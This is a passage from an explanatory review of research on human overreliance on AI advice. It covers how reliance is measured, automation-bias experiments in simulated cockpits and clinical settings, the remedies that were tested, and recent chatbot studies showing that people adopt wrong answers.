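# Disclaimers, cognitive forcing functions and overreliance on AI: what the experiments show

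## What is overreliance, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means following an AI system's advice when the advice is wrong. It arises with decision aids, which give a person a recommendation, an alert or an answer but leave the final decision to that person. Examples include software that marks a suspicious patch on a scan for a radiologist and a chatbot that answers a student's question. For about four decades, researchers have studied how people use such systems, at first in cockpits and lately with chatbots. In much of the recent work, they test whether changing the interface can help people catch more of the system's errors.

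A court case from September 2026 is an example of this error. The Supreme Court of New Mexico held a defense lawyer, Stephen Aarons, in contempt and fined him $5,000 for a brief in a murder appeal. Aarons had used ChatGPT to summarize the trial, and the brief cited testimony from witnesses who did not exist, including two police officers. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that he admitted to the court that he had not checked the facts or the legal authority before signing. In a Reuters report, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, Scarcella (2026) quotes him calling it "an honest mistake". Aarons told Reuters that he had not understood how far AI could "hallucinate", meaning make up facts.

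The opposite error is underreliance, which means rejecting AI advice when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the AI is wrong. Neither error is new. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology of the misuse and disuse of automation. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, a term from cockpit research for the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for and weighing of information. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overreliance" more broadly, to include handing over a decision that the person should have kept. Most experiments use the narrower sense because they can score it against a known answer.

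Designers have tried five kinds of remedy. A general disclaimer is a notice that the system can err, and it is the same for every answer ("ChatGPT can make mistakes"). An answer-specific warning marks all or part of an answer as doubtful, for instance by coloring the words with the lowest confidence scores. Explanations and sources give the user something to check the answer against. A cognitive forcing function adds a step at the moment of decision to make the user think before accepting advice. With restricted output, the system delays its answer, gives only part of it, waits until the user asks for it, or withholds it.

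A disclaimer or cognitive forcing function can reduce the number of wrong AI answers people follow in two ways. It can help them recognize wrong answers, or it can make them follow less advice overall, both good and bad. An experimenter who counts only the wrong answers followed can't tell which happened.

### Trust, verification and reliance

Trust is an attitude, verification is an act, and reliance is a choice. Any one of them can occur without the others. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank client who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

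Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for measuring behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and willingness to believe the system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, which leaves about 82% of the variation in behavior unexplained.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a sequence that starts with skepticism, the recognition that an answer may need checking. A skeptical user may then try to verify the answer, the attempt may or may not find the error, and the result may or may not change what the user does. Any step can fail to lead to the next. People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without having found anything wrong with it. Nearly all the studies the paper reviewed measured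 reliance, but few measured skepticism or checking directly. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear from the experiment whether people overlooked it, noticed it but did not check the answer, or checked and missed the error.

### The two-stage test

Researchers usually measure reliance with a procedure borrowed from research on human advisers. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then either keeps or changes the answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) and found that 20 used this procedure.

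Only disagreements count. If the participant says "fake", the AI says "fake" and the participant sticks with "fake", nobody can tell whether the advice did anything. That leaves four outcomes on a question with two options:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right advice followed |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong advice rejected |
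| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

With more than two options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which used the test to compare three remedies, counts a switch from one wrong option to another as overreliance, since the advice didn't help the participant.

Not all experiments count overreliance this way. Of the 22 in the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten use an older scheme, in which a wrong final answer that matches wrong advice is overreliance even if the participant had given that same answer before seeing the advice. Another ten use the disagreements-only scheme, and the remaining two assess whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. "Overreliance rates" from different papers may therefore measure different things.

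A more awkward problem is that the test changes the behavior it measures. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may anchor on their first guess, and note that in many real decisions nobody makes an independent judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Aarons, for example, had no summary of his own to compare with ChatGPT's. Bo and colleagues defend the procedure, arguing that paid online participants have little stake in the task, so showing them the advice immediately would inflate overreliance. Both points seem right. But making people commit to an answer before they see the advice is also a cognitive forcing function, so even the control group in a two-stage test receives a mild intervention against overreliance. Its overreliance rate is therefore probably lower than the rate among people who simply ask a chatbot and take the reply.

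The test is also harder to apply to long replies. It requires a correct answer and a clear choice between accepting and rejecting, but a chatbot's output is often partly right or a matter of taste. For example, the table above has no category for a forty-page brief that includes four invented witnesses.

### The measures and their faults

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from the first estimate toward the advice:

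weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice is the change in a person's estimate after seeing advice, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 500 jellybeans, hears 900 from the AI and settles on 700 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. When the first estimate is close to the advice, the gap is small and the value can become extreme. One participant in a study by Bo and colleagues guessed 600, received the advice 544 and then answered 4,480, for a weight of advice of −69.3. The researchers dropped values above 5 or below −5. The measure also ignores whether the advice was good, so it cannot distinguish overreliance from sensible deference.

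The same limit applies to the switch fraction, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. To bring correctness in, they and many others use a pair of rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed:

relative AI reliance = right advice followed / all disagreements in which following the advice would help

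relative self-reliance = wrong advice rejected / all disagreements in which following the advice would not help

Perfect behavior scores 1 on both rates, but neither rate means much alone. In a control group studied by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice but no explanations. Their relative self-reliance was 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues read as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. But their relative AI reliance was only 30%. They followed right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two. They mostly kept their first answers, which raises relative self-reliance even when people can't tell that the advice is wrong.

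Bo and colleagues combine the two rates into one number:

appropriate reliance ratio = relative AI reliance / (1 − relative self-reliance)

The denominator is the rate of following wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher ratio means they follow right advice more often. The hotel-review participants had a ratio of about 1.05. The ratio is useful for checking whether people can tell right advice from wrong, but it does not measure how well they perform, as a worked example shows.

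### What cutting reliance does to accuracy

Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. The user's first answer is then right on the other 30. If the user switches to the AI's answer 80% of the time and can't tell when it is wrong, they adopt 56 of its 70 right answers and 24 of its 30 wrong ones. They also keep their own correct answer on 6 questions, so 62 of their final answers are correct.

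Suppose a notice on the screen reduces how often the user follows the AI to 60%, whether the AI is right or wrong. The user now follows 18 wrong answers instead of 24, a quarter fewer, and an experimenter who measured only overreliance would report a success. But the user also follows only 42 of the AI's 70 right answers and finishes with 54 correct, eight fewer than before. A remedy that reduced the rate to 60% only when the AI was wrong would prevent the same six cases of overreliance and raise the score to 68.

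| AI right in | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Cases of overreliance | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80% | 80% | 24 | 62 |
| 70 | 60% | 60% | 18 | 54 |
| 70 | 80% | 60% | 18 | 68 |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 56 | 38 |
| 30 | 60% | 60% | 42 | 46 |

The last two rows reverse the verdict. When the AI is right in only 30 of the disagreements, the across-the-board cut lifts the score from 38 to 46. The general rule, with p for the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, is:

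accuracy on disagreements = p × (rate of following right advice) + (1 − p) × (rate of rejecting wrong advice)

Suppose a notice lowers the rates at which users follow right and wrong advice by the same amount, d. If p is the probability that the advice is right, accuracy changes by −d × (2p − 1), so it falls when p is above one half and rises when p is below. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same linear relationship for all two-option advice, including cases where the user and the AI agree. They also show that accuracy depends on which advice the user follows. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a user follows 70% of its advice, accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A user who cannot tell right advice from wrong should expect 58%.

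The rule adds two terms, so a combined score can rise when only one of them improves. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants were no better at overriding wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

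Accuracy counts every mistake equally, even when some do more harm than others. The blanket notice in the example stops the user from following 6 wrong answers but also 14 right ones, so it still helps overall if following a wrong answer does more than 14/6, or about 2.3, times the harm of rejecting a right one. That may well be true for a lawyer about to file a brief, but it probably isn't for somebody asking for a recipe.

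The appropriate reliance ratio can be higher for a person who gets fewer answers right. When p is 0.7, a person who follows 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2 and gets 74 of 100 disagreements correct. A person who follows 30% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice has a ratio of 3 but gets only 48 correct. Following both right and wrong advice less often can also raise the ratio while lowering the score. If the first person's rates both fall by 20 percentage points, to 60% and 20%, the ratio rises from 2 to 3 and the score falls from 74 to 66.

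Signal detection theory, a psychological account of how people tell a signal from noise, handles this case better. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use it to split reliance into discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and response bias, the general readiness to accept or reject advice. Both are calculated from the rates at which a person follows right and wrong advice, converted to z-scores (positions on a standard normal curve). Discrimination is the z-score for right advice minus the z-score for wrong advice, and bias is minus half their sum. The person who follows 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice has a discrimination of about 1.1. The blanket cut to 60% and 20% leaves discrimination unchanged but moves bias from −0.29 (a lean toward accepting) to +0.29 (a lean toward rejecting). The person at 30% and 10% has a discrimination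 of only about 0.8, despite following right advice at three times the rate of wrong advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of overreliance because it depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements with the user, and nothing available to the user shows which 70. The user's best policy is to follow the AI every time, yet under the usual definition this produces 30 cases of overreliance. Guo and colleagues would count none, because they define overreliance as following the AI more often than a rational person with the same information would. They divide the user's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They measure discrimination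 loss by comparing the user with an ideal user who follows the AI equally often but picks the best cases.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment that used questions from the Law School Admission Test. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when to follow the AI and when not to. Because every question in such a test is different, Guo and colleagues could only estimate upper and lower bounds on what a perfectly rational person could have known. If these estimates are roughly right, a remedy that only reduces reliance would help little on tasks of that kind.

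### How often the AI is right

In the rule, p is the AI's accuracy when it and the user disagree, which usually differs from its overall accuracy. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a novice is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they disagree in 34 cases out of 100. The AI is right in 27 of those, so p is about 0.79. If the user is instead an expert who is also right 90% of the time, p falls to 0.5. A blanket notice that considerably lowers the novice's accuracy would therefore have no effect on the expert's.

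Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. The AI's advice contradicted the person and was right in about 21% of all cases, and contradicted the person and was wrong in about 13%, so p is about 0.62. People adopted the right advice 34% of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80% of the time. By the rule above, they were correct in roughly 52% of disagreements, compared with 62% if they had always followed the AI. In these data, underreliance caused more errors than overreliance, and a notice that made people warier of the AI would have lowered their accuracy further.

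The AI advice in experiments is often much less accurate than this. Schemmer and colleagues built a classifier that was 86% accurate, but they picked the reviews so that it was wrong on 8 of the 16 each participant saw. Bo and colleagues also gave good and bad advice equally often. This is reasonable because a study of overreliance needs AI errors, and if errors were rare it would need a great many participants. But current AI systems are wrong far less than half the time on many tasks, and using such a high error rate biases the comparison between remedies by making general wariness look harmless. When the AI is right half the time, users who follow 60% of its advice instead of 80%, regardless of whether it is right, still get 50 answers out of 100 correct. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the same change lowers their score from 74 to 58.

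Putting a more realistic p into the rule while keeping the two following rates from a laboratory is better than ignoring the problem, but the rates themselves may change with the quality of the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on a highly skilled AI and too little on a less skilled one. Participants who have seen an AI fail on every other question may be more cautious than a user whose chatbot has been right all week.

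## What did research on cockpit and clinical decision aids find?

The decision aids in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals mostly gave short messages, such as an engine-fire alert or a computer's reading of a heart trace. A user who doubted a message could usually check it against an instrument or the original data. In experiments, many people followed wrong messages anyway, even when researchers had told them the aid could fail.

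Parasuraman and Riley reviewed the early work in 1997 and distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Trust, mental workload and risk influence that choice, but it is hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ widely. Misuse is overreliance, in which the operator stops monitoring the system properly or lets it bias a decision. It depends on workload, on how reliable and consistent the automation is, and on how noticeably the automation displays its state. Disuse is neglecting automation that could help, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. It can lead to both misuse and disuse.

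False alarms cause so much disuse because designers often ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose one flight in 1,000 has a certain fault, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 2% of healthy flights. In 1,000 flights it sounds about 21 times, and about 20 of those alarms are false. Crews who learn to ignore it are right nearly every time, but they will also ignore the alarm for the real fault. Hospitals have the same problem with computer warnings and call it alert fatigue. Adding warnings to prevent misuse may therefore cause disuse.

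### Wrong prompts in a simulated cockpit

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people doing the same flight tasks with and without an aid. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, eighty students each "flew" eight trials of just over eight minutes on a simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges entered a red zone. For half the students, a computer aid in one corner of the screen also announced events and recommended what to do.

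There were 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Failing to respond to an event because the aid was silent is an omission error, and carrying out a wrong instruction is a commission error. The average numbers of correct responses were as follows, with some of the figures worked out by subtraction from the averages that Skitka gives:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
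|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. The unaided students made almost no errors on these 12 events, so nearly all of the aided students' errors on them can be attributed to the aid.

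The aid still improved the total score by five. It added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled properly and subtracted about 0.52 for each one it got wrong or missed. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would stop improving the score once it failed on about 20% of events. In a real cockpit, the threshold would depend on what the errors were, because missing an engine fire is far worse than reporting a position late.

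The experimenters had told every student with the aid that it was not completely reliable and could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. This was in effect an early general disclaimer, and it was more useful than the line under a chatbot's text box because it told people what they could safely trust instead. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) paraphrases the warning as "Don't trust it completely."

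All 40 students who used the aid recalled that the instruments were accurate, and 37 recalled that the aid was not fully reliable. On average, they estimated that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. Despite these doubts, they often acted without checking the aid against the gauges and map on the same screen. Every student with the aid heard the warning, so the experiment can't show how many more errors they would have made without the warning.

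Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots of five other indicators that would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, yet on a questionnaire afterward they said the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Their memories may not have helped them notice the inconsistency. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

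### The attention account

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain such errors mainly by where people direct their attention. Complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. In Skitka's simulator, for example, the joystick task ran continuously. When an aid is usually right, the user can look elsewhere, and most of the time nothing goes wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey connect complacency with automation bias because a person who has stopped looking at the gauges will miss an event that the aid misses and will also have no readings to check a wrong instruction against.

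Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found a similar effect with prescribing software. People checked the safety of prescriptions less when they had decision support. When the support was wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors.

But some people look at the right data and still follow the wrong advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. To check a diagnosis, students had to click on tanks, flow meters and graphs, so the computer recorded what each one had looked at. Eleven students accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Six had skipped some of the data they needed to check it. The other five had looked at all of it, but when the experimenters questioned them immediately afterwards, four seemed to have taken in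 little of what they saw. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The fifth had apparently noticed that the data contradicted the diagnosis, but discounted the contradiction. A remedy that only makes people open the evidence would do little for these five.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. Their account would predict this, because knowing more about what a wrong answer looks like helps an expert only if the expert examines the case. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, reviews studies in which experienced physicians relied less on decision support and were better at recognizing bad advice. The paper also cites an experiment in which people monitored a system less well as they became familiar with it, so experience with a particular aid may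 even increase complacency.

Experience reduced radiologists' errors from following wrong advice but did not eliminate them in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

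How quickly complacency builds up is less clear. Reichenbach and colleagues expected students to be more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones, but found no significant effect. Six of the 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did after 20. Students also did not check significantly less as the session went on. Two hours in a laboratory may be too short to form the habits of someone who has used an aid for years.

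### The harm from wrong clinical advice

Goddard also pooled four experiments to estimate how much wrong computer advice adds to clinicians' errors. In three, physicians read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, with or without a computer's faulty interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors in either computer-generated or handwritten orders. Participants made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the faulty computer output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%.

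In the clinical experiments, bad advice led to about 12 additional wrong decisions per 100 cases in which it was given. That is much lower than the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students carried out, but the two figures measure different things. The flight tasks were easy, so nearly all of the 65% was due to the aid. Heart traces are hard to read, and the clinicians were wrong in 42% of cases without any help, which left fewer right decisions for bad advice to change.

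Goddard considers a change from a right answer to a wrong one the clearest evidence of automation bias. In four other studies, such changes occurred in 6% to 11% of all cases, including those with good advice. In one of the four, clinicians corrected a wrong diagnosis in 12% of cases and abandoned a right one in 6%. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50% even though 7% of answers went from right to wrong. Both systems helped overall, so general wariness of them would have reduced that benefit.

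### Which remedies reduced which errors

The researchers also tested ways to prevent these errors. In each experiment in the table below, they told all participants that the aid could fail, so the results show the effect of each remedy beyond that of a general warning.

| Remedy | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people they must verify each instruction | No effect | No significant effect (3.31 of 6, against 3.84) |
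| Showing "Verify" with each instruction | No effect | No effect |
| Working in pairs | No effect | No effect |
| Teaching people about automation bias | No effect | Fewer (2.59 of 6, against 3.84) |
| Experiencing missed alarms in training | Fewer at the next missed alarm (2 of 11 people, against 8 of 10) | No effect |
| Experiencing a wrong diagnosis early on | Not tested | Fewer (4.5% of people, against 20.4%) |

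The first four results come from a follow-up by Skitka with 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and 96 in pairs. All were told that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map. Some were also told that they must, and others received the same order with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The order alone did not help. Adding the explanation did, though students who heard it still carried out 43% of the wrong instructions. In the published version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern, with fewer commission errors and no change in omission errors.

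A plausible reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction prompts a trained student to remember the lesson and check, while a missed event gives no prompt. The "Verify" label appeared at the right moment, but students could ignore it and carry on, which a cognitive forcing function is meant to prevent. Skitka counted only errors on events that the aid got wrong or missed, so the results can't show whether trained students also rejected more of the aid's correct instructions.

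Pairs did no better than individuals at either task. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the screen and did multiplication problems. People often put in less effort when others share a task, and the arithmetic also competed for the co-pilot's attention. An organization that relies on a colleague's sign-off to catch an AI's errors may have the same problem, particularly if the colleague is busy with other work.

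Experiencing an aid's failures had a larger effect than being warned about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained engineering students on an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the test, it handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Eight of the ten students who had only been warned failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with two of the 11 who had also experienced misses in training. The groups were small, but a difference this large would be unlikely by chance.

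The lesson did not extend to the aid's other function, diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of all students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues mention, students had instead experienced wrong diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of an aid is unreliable and keep trusting the others.

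Reichenbach and colleagues confirmed that experiencing an early wrong diagnosis makes people less likely to accept a later one. Only two of the 44 students who had experienced an early wrong diagnosis accepted the critical one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The early failure lowered students' trust, which recovered only slowly over the following hours. It also led them to look at more of the relevant data (97.4%, against 92.0%) without taking significantly longer. The extra checking counts in the remedy's favor, because the data can confirm a right diagnosis as well as expose a wrong one.

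People can also learn this lesson from an error during real work, though an error in training does no damage. When the aid missed another fault later in Bahner's test, only two of nine students in the group that had merely heard the warning overlooked it, about the same rate as in the other group.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Goddard found two experiments in which holding people accountable for their decisions made them more vigilant and reduced automation bias. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever condition they were in. This correlation emerged only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may simply both feel accountable and check more. Imposing accountability may have had little effect because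 professionals already feel responsible for a flight.

### From alerts to chatbots

Chatbot users probably also fail to act on warnings they remember, as the students did. The students knew the aid could err, had instruments they knew to be accurate, and could check most instructions at a glance. A chatbot's user usually has no comparable instruments and can't check answers so quickly. To check the summary of the murder trial, Aarons would have had to go back to the trial record, which would have taken much of the time the summary saved. A notice is unlikely to make many people do a check that takes a day if they skip one that takes a second.

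Omissions are also harder to catch in a chatbot's answer than they were with the cockpit aid, because when the aid missed an event, a needle on the same screen still moved into a red zone. If a chatbot leaves an important witness out of a summary, nothing on the screen shows the omission.

Chatbots also differ from these aids in the form of their advice. Goddard cites a suggestion that displays describing a system's state cause less automation bias than displays that tell the user what to do, because a command removes a step from the user's reasoning. A chatbot often goes further and supplies finished work, such as a paragraph ready to paste into a brief. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than an answer warrants, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

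Chatbot users can often take as long as they need to read an answer, whereas pilots have to keep the aircraft on course while they use a decision aid. The attention account would therefore predict less complacency among chatbot users, at least when they are not busy with something else.

Experience of failure may transfer least well. The spacecraft aid had two functions, and students who learned to doubt one still trusted the other. A chatbot answers questions on any subject, so it can fail in far more ways than any training could demonstrate. A lawyer who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case may check every citation from then on but still trust its summary of a trial.

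## How often do people follow wrong answers from today's AI?

In recent experiments with reasoning puzzles, people who consulted a chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it about 60% to 80% of the time. Researchers measure this in the lab because chat logs show what users type next but little of what they believe or later decide, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out. In the lab, they can plant errors in the chatbot's answers and compare people's final answers with the correct ones.

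### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

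Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT on the same screen or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 worked alone:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

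Access to the AI raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 14 points when the AI was wrong. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But they infer the lack of scrutiny from the final answer, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

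The experiments also did not collect a first answer to compare with the final one. Since the planted error was the tempting answer, some participants would have given it anyway, and those who worked alone were wrong 54% of the time. The drop in accuracy therefore measures the harm better than the share of wrong answers adopted. Participants opened the chat on only 53% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer. If the AI had no effect when the chat stayed closed, the 14-point drop amounts to about 27 lost right answers per 100 consultations. Participants adopted about 80 wrong answers per 100 consultations, so perhaps a third of those replaced a right answer they would otherwise have given.

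Across the three experiments, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or on need for cognition (the motivation to think hard), were more likely to override a wrong answer and solve the puzzle themselves.

### Why the published rates are 73% and 80%

News reports and summaries of this work give two acceptance rates, about 73% and about 80%. Both count only the puzzles on which the participant opened the chat and the AI was wrong. The higher figure is from the first experiment alone, and the lower one pools all three, including groups that worked under special conditions:

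| Group | Wrong answers followed, when the participant opened the chat |
|---|---|
| First experiment | 79.8% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 57.7% |
| All experiments pooled | 73.2% |

Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, gives the 73.2% alongside the total of more than 9,500 trials, so a reader could easily mistake it for a share of all trials. The rate in the first experiment falls to about 42% (52.8% × 79.8%) if we count every puzzle for which the AI had a wrong answer, including those where the participant didn't open the chat.

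These rates alone don't show how often users go wrong in daily life, because that also depends on how often the AI errs. If the 42% rate held for an AI that was wrong on 5% of questions, people would adopt about two wrong answers per 100. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild" (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*).

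### Questions chosen to make the AI fail

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always allowed people to say that they didn't know.

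The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* lists the three best-known results together, but they come from different parts of the study:

- Access to AI cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% in an experiment with 310 people, in which the AI's answers were all wrong. In the other unpaid comparisons, the share was 17% to 36% without AI and 1% to 6% with it.
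- It cut accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% in the unpaid groups of several experiments combined.
- It raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale among unpaid participants in the one experiment that asked about confidence.

The loss of "I don't know" answers matters because people who admit they don't know may look up the answer. In one experiment, unpaid participants without AI got 28% of the questions right, declined to answer 32% and got about 40% wrong. With AI, they got 11% right, declined 2% and got 87% wrong. Since the share of right answers fell, the AI must have displaced some right answers as well as leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined.

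The accuracy figures come from an extreme case. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that a language model would probably invent an answer, and they used a model (Step 3.5 Flash) that nearly always did. They also put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. People using those models would probably have scored much higher than 9%, perhaps higher than people working alone.

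Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that was usually right, but the fall in "I don't know" answers may occur with one too, since people who can't tell whether an answer is right have the same reason to accept it either way. The fall also occurred when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Errors planted in the AI's answers also lowered the scores of physicians, who have expertise to draw on and more reason to be careful than people answering film trivia. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

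The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions as well as conventional resources, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT. One group received its suggestions unaltered, while the researchers had planted errors in three of the other group's six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group was which graded the diagnostic reasoning:

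| Measure | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got unaltered suggestions. If the errors didn't lower scores on those cases, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score.

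In the trial, wrong suggestions still misled physicians who had received 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have performed even worse when given wrong suggestions.

### Pay and feedback

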